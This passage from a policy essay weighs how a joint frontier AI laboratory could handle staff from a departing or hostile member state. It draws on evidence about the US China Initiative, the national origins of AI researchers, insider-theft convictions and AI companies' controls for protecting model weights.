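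British staff of the EU had a better position than I.S. because the EU and Britain had negotiated their residence rights. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britons already living lawfully in an EU country at the end of 2020 could generally stay and work there, whether or not they kept their jobs. The EU and Britain had years to settle this, whereas the Council of Europe expelled Russia three weeks after the invasion and made no such agreement with it.

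If the host of a joint AI project promises residence in advance, the promise belongs in the headquarters agreement, the treaty in which a host state grants an organisation its privileges. The agreement could let employees and secondees from a departing state stay for two years after their work ends and take another job. A promise from the director-general would not be enough, because a staff tribunal can order the laboratory to pay compensation but cannot order the host to let anyone stay.

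The host may object that this would force it to let people stay whom the laboratory no longer trusts. The host could keep the right to refuse someone residence on specific evidence, subject to review by its own courts. It also has a reason to agree, because people who have to leave may take their knowledge to the hostile state.

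## What excluding people by nationality costs

A laboratory that dismisses a state's citizens loses their work. It may also lose colleagues of the same origin whom the rule does not cover, and applicants who go elsewhere. Nobody has measured these losses in a joint project. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where economists have studied how scientists reacted to the government's campaign of just over three years to prosecute suspected Chinese espionage.

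### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets. It had reasons to focus on China. According to a department page reprinted by the USC U.S.-China Institute, about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade secret cases had some link to China.

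Prosecutors in the China Initiative had to charge individuals with crimes, so the programme was not a nationality rule. But 130 of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage, according to the magazine MIT Technology Review. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses the magazine's count of 77 cases. Only 19 of them included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Eight of those alleged theft for the benefit of a foreign government, and the other 11 alleged only theft of trade secrets.

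Many of the remaining cases concerned academics who had not declared a Chinese post or grant. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, most of them for paperwork errors or alleged false statements, and that more of the cases ended in dismissal than in conviction. Seven failed in the summer of 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Prosecutors dropped one against a researcher in Cleveland, then five more within two days in July. In September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Chinese Canadian engineering professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a post in China while taking money from NASA.

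The initiative also led to convictions, including that of Xiaorong You, the Coca-Cola chemist who photographed secret files on her screen. Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. According to WFDD (2022), a North Carolina radio station, he still considered the Chinese government a significant threat but called the initiative "not the right approach".

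### What scientists said they feared

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States. The figures below come from *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of their study, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023).

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65% worried about collaborating with people in China.
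- 61% had considered leaving the United States.
- 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 42% were afraid to conduct research.
- 35% felt unwelcome.

Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Those who felt unsafe chose from five possible reasons, most often government investigations of researchers of Chinese origin (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%). Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form.

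The survey used a convenience sample of people whom the organisers could contact and who chose to reply. Worried scientists probably had more reason to answer, so the percentages may be too high for the whole group. The timing also matters, because the survey opened a few months after the failed prosecutions. The survey measured intentions, and far fewer people leave than think about leaving.

### Departures and lost work

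Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later moved abroad. The number leaving each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, so moves there roughly quadrupled while moves elsewhere nearly doubled. That suggests that the United States was driving scientists away and China was also attracting them. China was spending heavily on science, and its universities offered good pay and prestige.

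Three other studies deal with this problem by comparing changes over time in two similar groups, one of which the tensions should have affected much more than the other.

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had earlier written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. The two groups followed similar trends until 2018, but the first fell behind from 2019, before the pandemic. By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed cases involving only 214 scientists, so most of those affected were probably never under investigation. In interviews, several scientists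 said they had become less willing to start projects with people in China.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, made a similar comparison of grants across science and engineering. Many scientists with Chinese co-authors changed their research topics, which on average reduced their loss of funding. Changing topics did not help scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in the most sensitive fields, such as electronics and nanotechnology. Li and colleagues counted grants awarded, not applications, so they cannot tell how much of the loss came from refusals and how much from scientists who stopped applying.

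Flynn and colleagues studied publication records and CVs that scientists had posted online. They found that the effects began around 2016, when hostility to China became prominent in the presidential campaign, two years before the China Initiative. The effects also reached ethnically Chinese people from other countries and people who were probably American-born. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. The researchers concluded that formal policy alone could not explain this, and that people were reacting to perceived hostility.

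| Finding | Study | Is it shown to be an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fewer papers and 10% fewer citations for life scientists with Chinese co-authors | Jia and colleagues | Fairly good evidence that the NIH investigations caused it, although the pandemic may have contributed |
| 17.5% less federal funding a year for scientists with Chinese co-authors | Li and colleagues | Fairly good evidence for US–China tensions in general, but not for any one policy |
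| Ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and 4% less likely to stay after graduating | Flynn and colleagues | Fairly good evidence for the tensions since 2016, weak evidence for any formal rule |
| 8–11% lower output among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States | Flynn and colleagues | The same |
| 75% more departures after 2018 | Xie and colleagues | Correlation only, since departures were already rising |
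| 61% had considered leaving | Xie and colleagues | What people reported, with no comparison group |

These studies are about universities, and a joint AI laboratory may be more like a company. Flynn and colleagues cite Sim and Hong (2025), who found that the tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. An employer might welcome that for a year or two, but people who work harder because they feel under suspicion may also be looking for another job.

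A larger gap is that nobody in these studies lost a job under a nationality rule. The studies measured how people who could still work reacted, whereas a laboratory that excluded people would lose all of their output.

### How much of an AI laboratory a rule could remove

Researchers usually estimate where AI scientists come from by the country of their first degree, using papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 27% of NeurIPS authors working at American institutions in 2019 had a first degree from China and 31% from the United States. By 2022 the Chinese share was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Economist repeated the count for the December 2025 conference, using 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers,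 and found about 35% from each country.

The count may not represent the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The Economist also found that 15% of 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Those people included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. When Meta announced its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, half its researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list.

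None of these figures is a count of citizens. Some people with a Chinese first degree have since become Americans, and a rule based on current citizenship would not cover them. Still, an American-style laboratory that excluded Chinese citizens could plausibly lose between a tenth and a third of its researchers. It could lose at least as many by excluding Americans. A joint project could have a very different mix of nationalities, especially if its members insisted on national quotas.

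Most people excluded by nationality would probably have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. But those ten did important work. One of them, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. A nationality rule would also push out many of the 87 who stayed.

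Home states can benefit a good deal from people who return. According to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, Ru and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese scientists who worked with a returning colleague produced better-cited research, by about 8% in the first year and 15% three years later. In the best-known case, the United States took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, in 1950 because it suspected he was a communist. It held him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

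The home state would gain less if it already had plenty of experts. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of 356 researchers credited on papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had never worked or studied outside China. The country that loses a scientist may also keep part of the benefit. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when an American-trained scientist leaves, the American share of patent citations to that person's work falls from 70% to 50%. But this could be measured because the work was public, and a laboratory could not expect much benefit from the secret work of an engineer it had sent home.

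### Rules at American laboratories

The United States also has rules that treat people differently because of their citizenship. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's budget law, the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from cooperating directly with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies without special permission. Prosecutors built their case against Anming Hu on this restriction.

The clause concerns institutions, but officials have sometimes applied it, or gone beyond it, to exclude individuals. In 2013 NASA's Ames research centre in California refused to let Chinese citizens attend a conference on planets around other stars, and several American astronomers said they would boycott the conference. Frank Wolf, the clause's author, pointed out that the clause did not apply to individuals, and NASA reversed the decision. In September 2025 NASA cut off Chinese citizens with American visas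 from its buildings and computer networks, including some students and contractors already working on its research.

Foreign citizens need approval to work on site at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and those from countries such as China and Russia face additional checks. More than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in the 2023 financial year, according to the Senate's intelligence committee. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of several countries, including China and Russia, from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless officials grant a waiver. The ban took effect in April 2025 and does not cover the other national laboratories.

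The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and tests AI systems, relies on visiting foreign researchers. In early 2026 it reportedly moved to limit how long they could stay and when they could enter its laboratories, and Democrats in Congress warned that the agency would lose expertise.

There seems to be no published study of how any of these rules affected research or how many leaks they prevented. The 2013 boycott is only an anecdote, but it shows that an organisation can lose the goodwill of people its nationality rule does not exclude.

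### What defenders of exclusion reply

Defenders of exclusion can fairly say that most of this evidence is about bad prosecutions. Scientists feared going to prison over a form, and a laboratory that ended contracts with notice and compensation would not pose that threat. Critics of the China Initiative made a similar distinction. Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University argued that grouping disclosure cases with espionage "does more harm than good", as CSET's *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* reports. Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department’s China Initiative* argued against using criminal law for simple failures to disclose foreign ties, but supported still pursuing theft.

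This explains some of the fear but probably not all of it. Flynn and colleagues found effects before the prosecutions began, and among people with no professional ties to China. The scientists in the survey worried almost as much about anti-Asian hate as about investigations. A rule that treated every citizen of one state as a risk might well add to this hostility, even if the laboratory applied it politely. No study separates the effect of a clear rule from the effect of bad cases, so the size of this harm is unknown.

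Their other reply is that losing one model could do more harm than all these effects combined. House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cites Christopher Wray, then FBI director, who said in 2022 that more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. The 10% fall in citations that Jia and colleagues measured is a small loss if excluding people prevents a hostile state from getting a dangerous model.

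The invented laboratory of 1,000 people gives this argument some support. With 100 staff from the departing state, screening everyone still left a 32% chance that at least one leaker remained. Excluding the rest of the 100 as well would cut that to about 16%. If 350 came from the departing state (35%, close to the share of Chinese-trained authors at American institutions), exclusion alone would cut the chance from about 98% to 48%. So exclusion prevents more leaks in the laboratories where it removes the most people. All these figures depend on the assumption that people from the departing state are ten times as likely to leak as their colleagues.

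Critics of exclusion can answer that a weaker laboratory is dangerous too. If the excluded researchers go home and help the hostile state build an equally dangerous model, the remaining members have protected one model's weights but lost part of their lead. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomacy over military force, argued in a March 2026 brief that restrictions risk weakening the American talent base more than the Chinese one, because American research depends on openness. This argument is more persuasive for students and published science than for a small team guarding model weights.

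The argument that a single loss could be catastrophic is also much stronger for the few people who can copy the weights than for everyone else. If only four of 40 such people came from the departing state, the laboratory could move them to other work with little disruption. But if that state supplied a third of the staff, about 13 of the 40 would have to move, and the laboratory might struggle to train its next model without them.

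## What is different about an AI project

No joint frontier AI laboratory is running yet, but seven governments are setting one up. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of work.

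According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states will form a consortium that will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that hires its own researchers. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The states are considering a further 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night.

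A company's employees would probably rely on ordinary employment law and national courts, rather than the administrative tribunals that hear international civil servants' cases. EU law generally forbids employers to treat one member state's citizens worse than another's, so EFAI could hardly dismiss all its Polish employees while Poland was still in the EU. The hostile state might also be one that never joined. If the United States fell out with Europe, AMD's engineers would be in much the same position as secondees from a departing state.

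EFAI may have little worth stealing, because its founders want open science. But they have not yet decided the terms on which it will publish its models and their parameters. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the states are still setting up the consortium and the body that will run the laboratory, so they still have time to write rules on staff and withdrawal.

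### Other plans for a "CERN for AI"

People use "joint AI project" for several different things, including shared computing centres, an institute that tests companies' models, and a project that builds frontier models itself. The last kind would have the most to protect. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposed merging the leading AI efforts into one highly secure project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied states, led by the United States. An earlier plan by Miotti and Wasil, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), proposes a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI under democratic oversight.

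The European plans give more detail on who could join. Under the plan from CFG, a Brussels think tank, member countries would have ultimate control. The first members would be the EU and its closest partners, possibly including Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology. CFG prefers to set the project up as a joint undertaking, a type of EU body whose staff normally come under the EU's staff rules. Those rules require citizenship of an EU member state but allow exceptions, as British officials found after Brexit, so a Canadian engineer might need an exception even if Canada joined.

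CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* reports that Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a centre founded by treaty. The Commission has used the phrase "CERN for AI" for its own investments in large data centres. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was "normally" for EU countries. Her statement concerns which states take part and does not settle whether a Swiss citizen could work there.

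Even an institute that only tested models would hold secrets. Chatham House notes that it would need privileged access to companies' most advanced models, so a disloyal employee could harm companies that had not agreed to the hire.

There seems to be no public draft treaty for a joint frontier laboratory that settles what happens to a departing state's citizens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft AI treaty in 2025, but it was meant to stop states from building superintelligence rather than to have them build it together.

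### What an insider could take, and how long it stays useful

Model weights are easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, but a hostile state would probably have them.

Stolen weights lose value as other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On that estimate, a state that steals an ordinary model gains about four months over a state that waits for an open-weight equivalent.

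Four months may be far too long for a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. It also reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker with a much better model might need only days to do serious damage.

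The average could also be a poor guide to a joint project's models. It is based on models whose capabilities outsiders can measure, but a laboratory might keep its best model to itself. Developers of open models may train them partly on the answers of closed models, a method called distillation, and they could not do this with a model that nobody outside the project could use. If the members also banned rival projects, there might be no open model to catch up, and the stolen copy could keep its value for years.

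Training methods are harder to protect because researchers remember them. They know which data mixtures worked, how the team fixed a failing training run and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments did not help. This knowledge keeps its value until somebody publishes or rediscovers it. Nobody seems to have measured how long that takes, though it is probably months or a few years. Khan's centrifuge designs stayed useful much longer, but centrifuge technology changes more slowly than AI.

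Knowledge of security weaknesses is different because the laboratory can make it useless by fixing them. An employee may know which door never locks, which server accepts an old password, or which administrator approves requests without reading them. The laboratory can repair the door and change the password within days of a member's notice, regardless of which staff stay, but correcting the administrator's habits will take longer.

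### How AI companies guard against their own staff

AI companies publish much more about how they protect their model weights than about how they check their employees. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. A hostile state would most like to recruit sophisticated insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights, but Anthropic amended its policy that same month so that this level of protection did not have to stop them.

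In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted discussion of sensitive projects to staff admitted to them, installed fingerprint scanners in some areas and blocked unapproved internet connections. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was paying some of its British staff not to work for rivals for up to a year after they left. This is expensive, but it gives the methods they know time to go out of date.

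Companies also have less freedom to choose staff by nationality than a joint project might. American law generally forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees or recent permanent residents because of their citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. A company can also lose staff over how it describes a country. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation was part of the reason.

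None of these companies can search police or intelligence records as a national vetting authority can, so their controls are a better model for limiting what staff can copy than for finding out who might want to.

### Engineers convicted of stealing AI secrets

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his own online storage. The files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI, but he did not take model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at the trial, whereas NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a 2025 indictment that alleged more than 1,000.

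While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither, and that while he was in China an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. A laboratory that relied on door records to find absent staff could be fooled in the same way.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had thrown out part of the conviction. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The theft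 was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding for the thefts to a year less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network and that he is appealing. Klaus Fuchs, by comparison, received 14 years. A laboratory that treats its secrets as trade secrets cannot expect the courts to deter many people.

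Excluding people by nationality would have kept Ding out, but a check on his travel and outside business might have done the same. Excluding people by nationality would not have stopped Anthony Levandowski, an American who worked on Google's self-driving cars and took files with him before he joined Uber. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him before he served his 18-month sentence. Xiaolang Zhang, who stole from Apple's car project and had planned to join a Chinese carmaker, was sentenced to 120 days in prison in 2024.

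None of the convictions that still stand in these cases shows that a government directed the theft. All three men had business plans of their own, which left a trail. An engineer copying one file for an intelligence service would be much harder to catch, so a joint project can learn more from these cases about careless thieves than about spies.

### One year's notice in a laboratory of 1,000

Suppose a member that is already hostile gives a year's notice to leave the laboratory of 1,000 people in the earlier examples. Of its 100 citizens there, 20 are secondees, 20 are users, 35 have fixed-term contracts and 15 have open-ended ones. The other ten are employees who also hold the citizenship of a remaining member. Four of the 100, all employees, can copy the weights.

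If the laboratory keeps everyone, nothing changes for the staff on the first day, but the departing state can recall its secondees and send others it trusts more, as Turkey did at NATO. Within three months the laboratory might have 20 new people chosen by a hostile government, so it would have to refuse the replacements. It would renew fixed-term contracts that ended during the year as usual, and dual nationals would need no special treatment. Unless the laboratory moved the four to other work, they could still copy the weights, including those of any model it trained that year.

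A laboratory that removes everyone closes all 100 accounts on the first day, before telling anybody. The secondees and users could leave within about eight weeks, the time the Pentagon gave the Turks in the F-35 programme. With CERN's notice periods, the fixed-term staff would leave the payroll after three months and the open-ended staff after six. If dual nationals were exempt, this would cost about 16 years of salary.

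But that assumes the contracts allow dismissal as soon as a state gives notice. Under a rule like the Council of Europe's, which applies only once a state has ceased to be a member, the laboratory would first have to keep those 50 employees on paid leave for the whole year, which would cost 50 more years of salary. The advantage of the slower route is that employees would go home after a year away from secret work, with knowledge a year old, three times Epoch AI's average lag, instead of the current knowledge they would take if sent home in the first weeks.

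If the laboratory cuts ties with institutes, the secondees and users lose access to anything secret on the first day and learn the date by which they need a new employer. After three months, most would probably still be looking. If they did as well as CERN's Russian users, about seven of the 40 would have found a new employer by the end of the year. The 60 employees would stay, including the four who could copy the weights, so the laboratory would have lost 33 people without dealing with its main risk.

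An institute can also be hard to classify. According to *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026), 244 researchers from JINR, the international institute near Moscow, and their relatives still had access to CERN's sites in November 2025, a year after CERN ended its agreement with Russia.

To judge each person separately, the laboratory would suspend the four people's access to the weights on the first day, keep them on full pay, and investigate them first. At eight checks a week, it would assess all 100 people in three months. Under the earlier screening assumptions, it would flag about 11 people, nearly all of them loyal, and spend the rest of the year on hearings and appeals. The dual nationals would go through the same checks. Secondees who passed would still have an employer that could order them home.

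| Group | Keep all | Remove all | Cut ties with institutes | Judge each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 secondees | Stay unless recalled | Gone in weeks | About 3 stay, with new employers | Stay if they pass and are not recalled |
| 20 users | Stay while their institutes agree | Gone in weeks | About 3 or 4 stay, with new institutes | Stay if they pass and their institutes agree |
| 35 fixed-term staff | Renewed as usual | Gone after three months, if the contract allows | Unaffected | Renewed if they pass |
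| 15 open-ended staff | Keep their jobs | Gone after six months, if the contract allows | Unaffected | Keep their jobs, some with less access |
| 10 dual nationals | Keep their jobs | Depends on the wording of the rule | Unaffected | Same checks as the others |

*Position after one year.*

Each answer needs different clauses in the founding treaty or the staff rules it authorises:

- To keep everyone, the members must leave out any citizenship condition, let the laboratory refuse replacement secondees, and promise not to put pressure on staff even after they leave.
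- To remove everyone, they need a ground for dismissal that applies from the day of notice, or from a council vote if the hostile state stays. It must say how it treats dual nationals and what compensation people get.
- To cut ties with institutes, they need agreements that lapse on notice unless the council renews them, and a right for people to change employer without their home state's consent.
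- To judge each person, they need a panel, a deadline for its decisions, a power to suspend access on full pay, and a second member's clearance for everyone who can copy the weights.

All four, including removal, also need the host state's promise of residence, because people need time to find somewhere safe to go.

None of the four deals with what the departing state can see without any staff in the project. The treaty should stop that state's council delegates from seeing secret papers, starting the day it gives notice. A member that hosts the project's computers could also copy any weights stored on them by sending in its own police, and EFAI's founders have not said which national sites will supply its processor-hours. A joint project could avoid this by storing weights only at sites it controls and keeping no usable copy in a state that has given notice.
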